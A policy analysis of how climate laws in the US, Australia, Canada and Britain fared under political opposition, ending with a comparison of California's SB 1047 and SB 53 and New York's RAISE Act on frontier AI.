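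Some of the bill's supporters blame the recession instead. Voters in 2009 cared more about jobs than about the climate, and opponents could present any rise in energy prices as a threat to wages and employment. Skocpol answers that the health care law passed during the same recession. Many also blame President Barack Obama for putting health care first, but he lobbied for House votes on the climate bill months before he did for health care.

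The Senate's 60-vote rule is harder to dismiss as a reason the climate bill failed. Democrats and their allies held exactly 60 seats when the Senate passed its health care bill in December 2009, and all 60 voted for it. They lost one of those seats the next month, but by then the House could accept the Senate's bill and Congress could amend it by simple majority. The climate bill never passed the Senate. Skocpol accepts that the rule, combined with the Democrats' regional divisions, made the climate bill's defeat unsurprising. Her argument better explains why the campaign faded so quietly than where the missing votes could have come from.

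Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* attributes the bill's defeat mainly to the Republican Party's move to the right, and argues that business no longer had the most influence in the party. Skocpol largely agrees. Conservative activists and donors could punish Republicans who compromised, and companies could do little to protect them. This explains why USCAP's central assumption failed, but it also casts doubt on Skocpol's remedy, because a network of unions and community groups might not have persuaded those Republicans either. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol argued that the whole plan had been bad, in reply to critics who thought the campaign had only made mistakes near the end.

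The defeat also left opponents of climate regulation stronger. Skocpol found that the campaign had stirred up determined opposition and given opponents practice in mobilising voters, and after 2010 Republican candidates competed to denounce climate regulation. A bill can therefore have a kind of self-undermining feedback even if it never takes effect.

### Subsidies before restrictions

In a 2015 article in *Science*, Jonas Meckling and three co-authors argued that governments should help clean industries grow before tightening climate policy, because those industries would then lobby for stricter rules. In 2017 Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner described a sequence in which subsidies create companies with a stake in climate policy and make clean technology cheaper. This lowers the cost of a later carbon price, so fewer people have reason to oppose it.

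In Olson's terms, the sequence starts with concentrated benefits and imposes concentrated costs only once the law has organised defenders. Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed* connects this idea, known as the "green spiral", to research on the Montreal Protocol by Nina Kelsey, one of Meckling's co-authors in 2015. Chemical companies that had invested in CFC substitutes wanted other firms to need those substitutes too.

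In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), a study of clean energy laws in American states, Leah Stokes found that electricity companies and fossil fuel producers had weakened several of these laws before the new industries were strong enough to protect them. She was more hopeful about the national subsidies. According to The Daily Climate's *Republicans weigh clean energy incentives as political winds shift*, she expected corporate investment and lobbying to help save the main credits even under Republican control.

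The Inflation Reduction Act created or expanded 20 tax credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The credits rewarded companies for generating clean electricity, making batteries and solar panels, and capturing carbon dioxide, and helped people buy electric cars. *Same old story with a different ending*, a study of climate policy specialists over 12 years, describes the law as a compromise that encouraged clean energy without penalising fossil fuels.

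Democrats passed the 2022 law through reconciliation, a procedure for taxes and spending that needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. The procedure is largely closed to regulation, so it favoured subsidies over a cap. No Republican in either chamber voted for the law, as Utility Dive notes.

Most of the money nevertheless went to places that elected Republicans. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* reports that Republican districts had 85 per cent of planned investment and 68 per cent of jobs, and describes the pattern as politically intentional. In January 2025, the Oxford Smith School's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* examined each district and identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose repeal. The Republican majority was so small that a few of them could have stopped it.

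### The Republican letters and votes of 2025

Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to end the energy credits, and in 2025 Republicans needed savings to help pay for a large tax cut. Eighteen House Republicans had already asked their leaders in August 2024 to spare the credits, according to Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*. On 9 March 2025, 21 House Republicans told the chair of the tax committee in a letter that companies had planned investments around the credits and that ending them early would raise electricity bills. A month later, four Senate Republicans, Lisa Murkowski, John Curtis, Thom Tillis and Jerry Moran, warned against full repeal.

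The signers made requests in their letters but did not threaten to vote no. Buddy Carter of Georgia, who signed the March letter, told a reporter that the credits were "not a red line" (Brugger (2025), in *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*). His district had seven projects related to the law, with 4,462 promised jobs.

In May, 14 of the 21 signers objected to the first draft of the tax bill. Party leaders then sped up the phase-outs to satisfy conservatives who wanted the credits gone. The bill passed the House on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reports that 13 of the 14 voted for it and that the other, Andrew Garbarino, missed the vote but supported the bill. If any one of the 13 had voted no and the other votes had stayed the same, the bill would have failed.

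Thirty-eight other Republicans had called for full repeal. Only ten of them had projects in their districts, and 28 came from districts so Republican that a primary challenger was a bigger threat than a Democrat. The 38 were also more willing to vote against their leaders than the members who favoured the credits. Those members had local jobs to consider, but their own careers usually depended at least as much on Trump's goodwill as the jobs did on the credits.

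Two weeks after the vote, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate to soften the bill and said they were proud to have prevented a full repeal. The Senate passed its version 51 to 50 on 1 July, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Only three Republicans voted no, according to EY's *Senate vote sends OBBBA tax and spending cut bill back to House* (2025), and Tillis was the only one of them who had signed the April letter. Two days later, all 21 signers of the March letter voted for the final bill, according to The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025). One of them, Don Bacon of Nebraska, said permanent tax cuts had mattered more. The only House Republicans who voted no were Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick. Fitzpatrick had signed the June letter to the Senate.

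### Which credits survived

The signers did get some changes. Murkowski, Curtis and the two Iowa senators, Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst, secured the removal of a new tax on wind and solar projects that a late Senate draft had added, according to E&E News' *Last-gasp megabill negotiations eased assault on renewables*. The group also won developers an extra year to start building and still claim the full credit. Apart from the last row, the table follows the Congressional Research Service.

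| Tax credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| New wind and solar power | Projects must start construction by 4 July 2026 or produce electricity by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and other zero-emission power | Full credit for projects that start construction before 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by about 40% for carbon that companies reuse |
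| Manufacturing of clean energy parts | Earlier end for wind parts and critical minerals; coal for steelmaking added |
| Purchase of electric cars | Ended in September 2025 |

Congress also made most of the surviving credits subject to restrictions on foreign ties. Its tax staff expected the changes to the two main credits for new clean electricity to save about $152 billion by 2033. They expected the manufacturing credit to cost roughly half as much as before. Wind and solar plants that had started construction before 2025 kept the older credits they qualified for, so the changes mostly affected plants and factories that did not yet exist.

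### Why some industries fared better

Supporters of the subsidies had hoped that both companies and voters would defend them. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) tested the hope about voters in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*. They surveyed 5,026 Americans in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new clean energy projects. The fifth of people living nearest to a project were about six percentage points more likely to have noticed one than the fifth living farthest away in the same state. They were no more likely to say that President Biden was responsible for such investment. The survey could have missed a small effect but was large enough to rule out one above about seven points.

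In Pierson's terms, the benefits were visible but not traceable. Nationally, 41 per cent of respondents held Biden responsible for clean energy investment in their state, while 49 per cent named their governor. Governors made public statements about far more of the new factories than the Biden administration did, and companies thanked state and local officials most often.

Governors had often earned some of the praise, because states offered their own subsidies. The survey also took place while many projects were unfinished, and it did not look separately at people who had got jobs from them. But election results are consistent with the survey. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compares counties that received investment because of the law with similar counties that did not, and finds no consistent reward or punishment for either party in 2024.

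Companies can trace a benefit to a law more easily than voters can, because they employ people to do it. Gazmararian and colleagues therefore think feedback is more likely to work through organised business. The car industry fits this view. According to Gazmararian, it seems to have lobbied harder for the manufacturing credit than for the credit that helped people buy electric cars, and the manufacturing credit survived in reduced form. But a company has less influence over a legislator who thinks local voters will never connect a closed factory with a vote in Congress.

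Nuclear power is the clearest success for an organised industry. Morgan Lewis' *The Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on Nuclear Tax Incentives* (2025) describes how the House bill would have ended nuclear credits early, but the final law largely spared them. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, had organised a letter to Congress defending them. Many Republicans had also favoured nuclear power long before 2022, and the same is broadly true of geothermal energy and carbon capture. Gazmararian points out that the technologies that kept their credits already had support in both parties, so the credits may have survived more because of this older support than because of anything the 2022 law created.

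Wind and solar companies had received more help for longer and still lost the most. Grassley wrote the original wind tax credit in the early 1990s. CNN (2025) interviewed more than a dozen legislators, lobbyists and executives and found that Trump's personal opposition was the biggest obstacle. The industry was also divided. Its main trade association represented oil companies, utilities and banks as well as wind and solar developers, and its head admitted that members' separate concerns had weakened the lobbying. Large technology companies wanted the electricity for data centres but mostly stayed out of the lobbying until the end, partly because they feared retribution from Trump.

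The wind and solar credits were also targets because they were expensive, but the search for savings does not fully explain Congress's choices. Congress made the carbon capture credit more generous, at a cost of about $11 billion, while it was cutting the others.

### What local investment bought

Investment in Republican districts won wind and solar companies better terms but hardly any votes against the bill. One energy lobbyist told CNN that the final text gave projects four to five more years, whereas the White House had wanted to end the credits altogether. Members with factories at home could bargain over deadlines without challenging Trump in public. The theory of subsidies first requires an industry strong enough to win new restrictions on its competitors, and an industry that can only delay its own losses is not that strong.

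Less than three years passed between the signing of the 2022 law and its partial repeal. Companies had announced $843 billion of clean energy investment since 2022 but had spent only $321 billion when the House was considering repeal, according to The Daily Climate's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks*. Factories that are still being planned have no workers to oppose the end of a subsidy. With a few more years, many more of these projects would have been employing people, buying from suppliers and paying local taxes. More time alone would probably not have protected the subsidies, though, since wind power's tax credits were still vulnerable after three decades.

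The party-line vote of 2022 made it harder to build support. Trump and other Republicans called the credits the "Green New Scam", and any Republican who defended them would be admitting that Democrats had done something useful. Companies with projects in Republican states had a reason to leave the law out of their announcements. The Biden administration seems to have been cautious as well. When its officials spoke about a new factory, they mentioned the infrastructure law of 2021, which some Republicans had supported, 71 per cent of the time and the Inflation Reduction Act 47 per cent of the time. Gazmararian and colleagues suspect that the officials feared turning local opinion against the projects.

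Laws passed with votes from both parties held up better. Clean Air Task Force's *Taking Stock of Energy and Climate Policy Since 2020* finds that Congress's three bipartisan energy and climate laws remain largely intact, though the group expects them to achieve less than planned under Trump. Opponents also had to concede less in these laws, so the comparison probably overstates how much a few Republican votes would have protected the Inflation Reduction Act.

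It is also unclear whether Democrats could have won Republican votes. They had spent 2009 and 2010 looking for Republican senators to support a climate bill and found none. Reconciliation let them pass the 2022 law without any, but it also let Republicans undo much of that law with 50 senators and the vice president.

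## Climate laws in Australia, Canada and Britain after elections

Australia and Canada introduced carbon prices that households paid through their energy costs, and in both countries the opposition campaigned to "axe the tax". Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after it began. Canada's governing party ended the consumer charge itself in 2025, shortly before an election, but kept a price on industrial emissions. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 places duties on the government instead. It is still in force, but the Conservatives, who once campaigned for it, now promise to repeal it.

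### Australia's carbon price

Before the August 2010 election, Prime Minister Julia Gillard promised that a government she led would not introduce a carbon tax. Her Labor Party then lost its majority and needed the Greens and independents to stay in office. Her government's carbon price passed the House of Representatives by 74 votes to 72 and the Senate by 36 to 32. From July 2012, about 350 large emitters had to pay A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The government planned to switch to a market in permits after three years, but until then the fixed price worked much like a tax. So opponents could accuse Gillard of breaking a promise as well as raising bills.

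The government had tried to prevent a backlash with compensation. The Treasury expected the carbon price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week, and the government provided tax cuts and higher benefits worth A$10.10. Industries that emitted a lot and competed with imports received most of their permits for free.

The average household was supposed to end up 20 cents a week better off, but the compensation was hard to connect with the carbon price. It arrived through payslips and pensions, while the cost appeared in electricity bills, which had already been rising steeply for years because of spending on the grid.

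Tony Abbott, the leader of the conservative opposition, also promised to keep the existing tax cuts and pension increases after ending the carbon price. Voters who believed both Abbott and the Treasury would have expected repeal to save the average household A$9.90 a week and cost it nothing. Compensation gives people a reason to defend a policy only if they expect to lose the money when the policy ends.

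Abbott's coalition won the 2013 election, and in July 2014 the Senate voted 39 to 32 to repeal the carbon price. The economists Marianne O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo estimated that the carbon price had cut emissions from electricity generation by 11 to 17 million tonnes in two years, a benefit few voters could have noticed.

### Why the Clean Energy Finance Corporation survived

Labor and its allies had also created three climate bodies: the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public investor with A$10 billion for clean energy projects; an agency that gave grants for renewable energy; and an advisory body called the Climate Change Authority. Abbott wanted to abolish all three, but he needed new laws to do so and his coalition had no majority in the Senate. The mining businessman Clive Palmer, whose small party held decisive votes there, supported repealing the carbon price but not abolishing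 the three bodies. The Senate twice rejected a bill to close the finance corporation.

The Climate Commission, which explained climate science to the public, had no such protection because the Labor government had set it up without passing a law. Abbott's government closed it the day after taking office.

The finance corporation's founding law also gave it A$2 billion a year for five years, so Abbott could not cut off its funding simply by leaving it out of the annual budget. Ministers could set its general investment policy but could not choose its projects. It expected its loans and investments to earn a return, which weakened the case for closing it to save money, and households paid no visible charge for it. In 2015 the government told it to stop investing in wind farms and small solar projects. Malcolm Turnbull, who replaced Abbott as prime minister that September, withdrew the instruction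 and later gave up the plan to abolish the corporation.

The other two bodies remained in law but were weakened. Parliament took A$500 million from the grants agency in 2016, and the Climate Change Authority lost most of its staff, so it could do much less of the work Parliament had created it to do.

Australia later brought back a carbon price for large industrial sites. Abbott's government had legislated emission limits for sites that emit more than 100,000 tonnes a year. These limits took effect in 2016 but were too loose to require much. In 2023 a Labor government began lowering them by 4.9 per cent a year. Sites that exceed their limit must buy credits, but households pay no separate charge.

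### Canada's rebates

Canada's Liberal government introduced its consumer carbon charge in April 2019, in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. The charge began at C$20 a tonne and reached C$80 in 2024. The government returned most of the money to households through a rebate based on family size, with 10 per cent extra for rural households. Unlike Australia's compensation, these payments depended on the charge. The official budget watchdog calculated in 2019 that about 80 per cent of households would receive more than they paid.

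The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three co-authors (2022) tested whether these payments built support. They surveyed people in five provinces up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the charge and the first rebates. Of the 3,313 people who answered the first survey, 899 completed all five. Ontario and Saskatchewan had the federal charge and rebate, while the other three had different arrangements for most of the study.

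| | Ontario | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they had received a rebate | 55% | 75% |
| Average rebate | C$217 | C$444 |
| Average estimate of the rebate | C$149 | C$268 |
| Estimated their rebate to within C$100 | 24% | 19% |
| Change in support for carbon pricing over the study | Under 2 points | Up 5 points, to 32% |

Party loyalty mattered far more than the rebate. In the last survey, 75 per cent of Liberal supporters in Ontario favoured carbon pricing, compared with 32 per cent of Conservatives. In Saskatchewan the figures were 81 and 13 per cent. Conservatives also gave lower estimates of their rebates.

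An experiment in the study tested whether better information would help. Half of 605 respondents in the two provinces saw a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate prominently displayed. They raised their estimates of what they had received, but their support for carbon pricing did not change. They also became less likely to think the rebate covered their costs, an effect concentrated among Conservatives. Perhaps the exact figure looked small compared with the costs they imagined.

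Switzerland has paid a carbon tax rebate since 2008, as a discount on health insurance. In a survey of 1,050 residents in December 2019, 12 per cent knew that the government returned carbon tax revenue to the public, and 85 per cent did not know about the discount on their bill. The researchers asked half of the respondents to fetch their insurance papers and then showed them the amount, 5.35 francs a month. This modestly raised support for the existing tax, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise support for a higher tax.

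The experiments measured the effect of telling people about money they were already getting, so they cannot show what would have happened without a rebate. During the study, the Canadian payments came through tax returns. From 2022 the government paid them directly every three months, which should have made them easier to notice. In 2024 it renamed them the Canada Carbon Rebate so that people would know what they were for.

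People also disagreed over whether they gained. The budget watchdog later added estimates of lost wages and investment income, and by that measure many households were worse off. Opponents quoted those results widely. In 2024 the watchdog admitted that it had mistakenly included the effects of the industrial price, and its corrected estimates showed smaller losses.

### The end of the consumer charge

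In October 2023 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau exempted home heating oil from the federal carbon charge for three years. The exemption mainly helped the Atlantic provinces, where many people heated their homes with oil and Liberal legislators were under pressure. Families elsewhere who used natural gas wanted the same relief, and Saskatchewan stopped collecting the charge on gas for home heating. The exemption weakened the government's claim that most families gained from the policy, because those families should not have needed an exemption.

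Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and on his first day as prime minister cut the consumer carbon charge to zero from 1 April. Parliament had let the cabinet set the rate by regulation, so he could reverse the policy without a vote, as with American tariffs. British Columbia, which had taxed carbon since 2008, also ended its own consumer tax on 1 April.

The Liberals won the election later that month. By then voters were preoccupied with Trump's tariffs and threats to annex Canada, so the result does not show how much dropping the charge helped. High inflation had made any charge on fuel harder to defend, and Trudeau had become unpopular for other reasons. But the rebates had not won enough support for the charge for the Liberals to risk keeping it.

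### Canada's price on industry

Large industrial sites in Canada pay only for emissions above a benchmark based on how much they produce. Suppose a site emits 100,000 tonnes, its benchmark is 80,000 tonnes and the price is C$95 a tonne. It pays C$1.9 million, whereas a price on all its emissions would cost it C$9.5 million. It still saves C$95 for each tonne it cuts. A site that emits less than its benchmark earns credits it can sell, which gives cleaner companies a reason to defend the system.

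Alberta provides the closest comparison between carbon prices on industry and on consumers. A conservative government introduced an industrial price there in 2007, and a left-wing government added a consumer charge ten years later. When conservatives returned to power in 2019, they repealed the consumer charge within weeks but kept a price on industry. The voters and the governing party were the same in both cases, so who saw the cost probably mattered.

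The industrial carbon price also has weaknesses. The federal Conservatives promised in 2025 to end the national requirement for it, so it might not have survived if they had won. Alberta froze its price at C$95 a tonne in May 2025, and a surplus of credits let companies buy them for much less. In November 2025 Carney and Alberta's government agreed to work towards an effective price of C$130. A government or company can weaken this kind of system through benchmarks and credit rules that few voters keep track of.

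### Britain's Climate Change Act

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, drafted a British climate bill in 2005 and won the support of 412 members of Parliament. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) describes how the Labour government resisted until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the idea to improve his party's image. Labour did not want to be the only major party against it. In October 2008, 465 MPs, including 131 Conservatives, backed the bill, and five Conservatives opposed it.

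The Act originally required Britain to cut its emissions to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050. A Conservative government raised this to 100 per cent in 2019, a target known as net zero. Britain can still emit some greenhouse gases under this target if it removes an equal amount.

Governments must also set carbon budgets 12 years in advance, each limiting total emissions over a five-year period. Emissions can be higher in a cold year as long as the five-year total stays within the budget. The government chooses how to meet each budget, but it must publish a plan capable of meeting it. The High Court ruled two plans unlawful, in 2022 and 2024. Each time the government had to write another plan, but it did not have to pay a fine or adopt any particular policy.

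Britain's Climate Change Act created the independent Climate Change Committee, whose experts recommend carbon budgets and report each year on progress. The government must respond but can reject the advice. Cameron had wanted the committee to set the targets itself, but Labour refused.

### The committee's influence on Parliament

Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan (2021) collected every mention of Britain's Climate Change Committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used its analysis, mostly to hold the government to account or argue for stronger policy. The researchers found little sign that ministers used it merely to justify decisions already made. The London School of Economics reports 484 citations of the committee in the House of Commons, almost five times as many as for the UN's climate science panel, and 372 in the House of Lords.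 MPs and peers mentioned the committee in debates on 21 new government bills, including some on water and housing.

These figures show that politicians found the committee useful, but not that it changed anyone's mind. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, 2018) found that opposition politicians used the committee's analysis particularly often. They may already have wanted stronger policy and cited the committee because ministers found it hard to dismiss. Fankhauser was also a member of the committee until 2016, for most of the period the study covers.

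Parliament did not always follow the committee's advice. It asked for an extra review of the carbon budget for 2023 to 2027 before adopting it, and in 2016 it left international shipping out of the budgets, although the committee had recommended including it.

### The Conservative pledge to repeal the Act

On 2 October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act and abolish the committee. In *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), the Conservative Party blames the Act for high energy bills, the decline of manufacturing and lawsuits that delay roads and airports. It calls the committee unaccountable and proposes an energy strategy that puts low prices first. Theresa May, who introduced the net zero target as prime minister, called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*).

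Carbon Brief notes that the Act does not tell ministers which policies to adopt. It also quotes the energy researcher Jim Watson as saying that gas prices were the main cause of high bills. The Conservatives have a stronger argument about the Act's indirect effect, since a binding target limits ministers' ability to drop an unpopular measure without replacing it.

Britain's Climate Change Act was still in force in early December 2026, and Parliament was still following its procedures. On 24 June the Commons approved the next carbon budget, for 2038 to 2042, by 332 votes to 94 (Ayes and Noes, *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*). Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Reform UK, a populist party further to the right, opposed it (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*). In 2008 Conservative MPs had supported the Act by 131 votes to 5.

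By September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, but Labour remained in power. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, was due to propose a repeal bill on 2 September (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Such motions let an MP speak briefly for a bill and very rarely lead to a law. A week later MPs questioned the chief executive of the Climate Change Committee, which had found in its latest report that the government was cutting emissions too slowly (Environmental Audit Committee, *Progress on climate change mitigation*, 2026). The Conservatives have since hardened their position. They now require parliamentary candidates to commit to scrapping the 2050 target, according to *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier* (Bright, 2026), a hostile opinion piece.

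A future British government with a majority could repeal the Act with an ordinary law. The House of Lords could delay the repeal, and campaigners could argue in court that repeal without a replacement breached Britain's treaty obligations. Both obstacles are weaker than the one Abbott faced in Australia, where the Senate could reject his bills outright.

### Whether independent advice created the consensus

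Some observers credited the Act and its committee with keeping British parties in agreement on climate change. Matthew Lockwood, who applied Patashnik's ideas about lasting reforms to Britain, already doubted this in *The political sustainability of climate policy* (2013). He found that the Act had produced some support among businesses, but not enough to protect it from party conflict. In the University of Sussex's *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (2025), he argued that the committee had always depended on that agreement between the parties.

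The order of events supports him, because the parties competed to back a climate law in 2006, two years before the committee existed. The agreement was also weaker than the 2008 vote suggested. In a July 2008 survey, a third of Conservative MPs were not convinced that people were causing climate change, and in 2010 a sample of 141 Conservative candidates ranked cutting Britain's carbon footprint last of 19 priorities. The committee's advice did not stop the Conservatives from changing course once Reform UK began to compete for their voters.

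Lockwood also thinks the Act created too few supporters. Cutting emissions often changes existing jobs without creating new ones, and unions complain that many new green jobs have worse conditions than those in oil and gas. Wind and solar power have become cheaper, but consumers still pay for older subsidies, and gas often sets the price of electricity.

Chan, Averchenkova and Keuschnigg defend the committee, arguing that independent bodies improve the evidence behind policy and encourage governments to think further ahead. That can be true even if the committee did not create the consensus. Its trusted figures probably helped parties that already agreed with each other to raise their targets, and made it harder for ministers to hide a lack of progress. Denmark relied more on agreements between parties, and ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy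 responses* cites research suggesting that the Danish advisory council had little influence. Parties therefore do not seem to need an influential committee to reach agreement.

### Costs to consumers, costs to firms and duties on government

Consumers in Australia and Canada could see the cost of carbon pricing more easily than the compensation, so the policy weakened its own support. Rebates therefore seem to do little to protect a policy with a visible cost, even if most people gain overall.

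Industrial carbon prices lasted longer, partly because voters rarely saw them and some companies could profit from them. The companies that paid still had a strong incentive to seek looser benchmarks and cheaper credits.

The British Act charges nobody directly, which helps explain why it drew little opposition for so long. But it also gives few people a benefit they would miss, and opponents eventually linked it to energy bills. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) says the political consensus "has broken down" and attributes this to a gas price shock and the rising cost of living. It cites polling in which 60 per cent supported the net zero target and about a quarter opposed it. Three-quarters of the opponents expected the target to leave them worse off.

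Like the industrial carbon price and the British Act, most frontier AI rules do not charge consumers directly. This makes them less vulnerable to a campaign like "axe the tax", unless opponents persuade people that the rules make AI services worse or more expensive. An independent committee could expose quiet changes to thresholds or reporting rules, but it would still need legislators willing to act on its advice.

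## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California and New York enacted the first American laws on frontier AI, and both are milder than the bills their legislatures first passed. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to weaken it.

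### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year.

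If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sued for damages.

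The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action backed SB 1047 and, after the veto, promised more legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Many academics and start-ups that relied on open models, whose weights anyone can download, also opposed it because they feared that developers who published a model would be held responsible for what others did with it. An early version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, had counted dangerous capabilities even if they appeared only after outside experts modified the model. But the shutdown requirement applied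 only to models a developer directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Wiener made several concessions before the final votes. He exempted companies that fine-tuned someone else's model (trained it further on new data) from a developer's duties unless they spent more than $10 million on computing power. He replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with one for reasonable care, which thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, calls the default standard in common law. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties before any harm occurred unless the threat was imminent. Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, an oversight office in the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analysed, but kept a nine-member board to approve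 the state's rules.

Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most opponents did not change their position. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observed that critics in academia and at smaller companies largely kept opposing the bill despite substantial concessions, and expected them to organise faster against the next one.

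### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

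Addressing Newsom's objection about small models would take a law with wider coverage. Yet SB 53, which he signed, has the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 fits his request for evidence better, since it mostly requires companies to disclose information.

### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. It cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden its own research on smoking and cancer. It advised against thresholds based on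 a company's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek could build influential and potentially risky models.

In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the report, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. In early September, days before the final votes, he cut it back to reduce opposition.

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses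 internally. Smaller frontier developers need to publish little more than a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also bars them from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) criticised this limit in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

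Anthropic was cautious in its letter on SB 1047 but fully endorsed SB 53. In a letter included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published similar frameworks but might face growing pressure to weaken them to compete. The law therefore placed little extra burden on Anthropic and stopped its rivals from gaining an advantage by disclosing less.

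The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted lower penalties and at least 60 days to correct a violation. Citing the expert report, they also argued that the bill should cover risky models from small developers. That argument had merit, but wider coverage would have given more companies a reason to oppose the bill.

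SB 53's supporters included unions, children's groups and the University of California. Like SB 1047 before it, the bill promised a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the university might host, and gave unions three seats on the body that would design it. Even the planning depended on later funding. American unions accepted a similar promise in 1962, when they supported lower tariffs in return for aid to workers.

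### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The bill's sponsors had already removed a requirement for independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

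In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the later changes to pressure from the technology industry. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators amend it, then signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
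|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m in training costs; large-scale fine-tuning above $10m | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m in revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m in computing costs; some distilled models | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Public safety framework, report on each new model, confidential summaries of internal risks | Safety plan, safeguards, no release at unreasonable risk | Same as SB 53, plus registration and fees |
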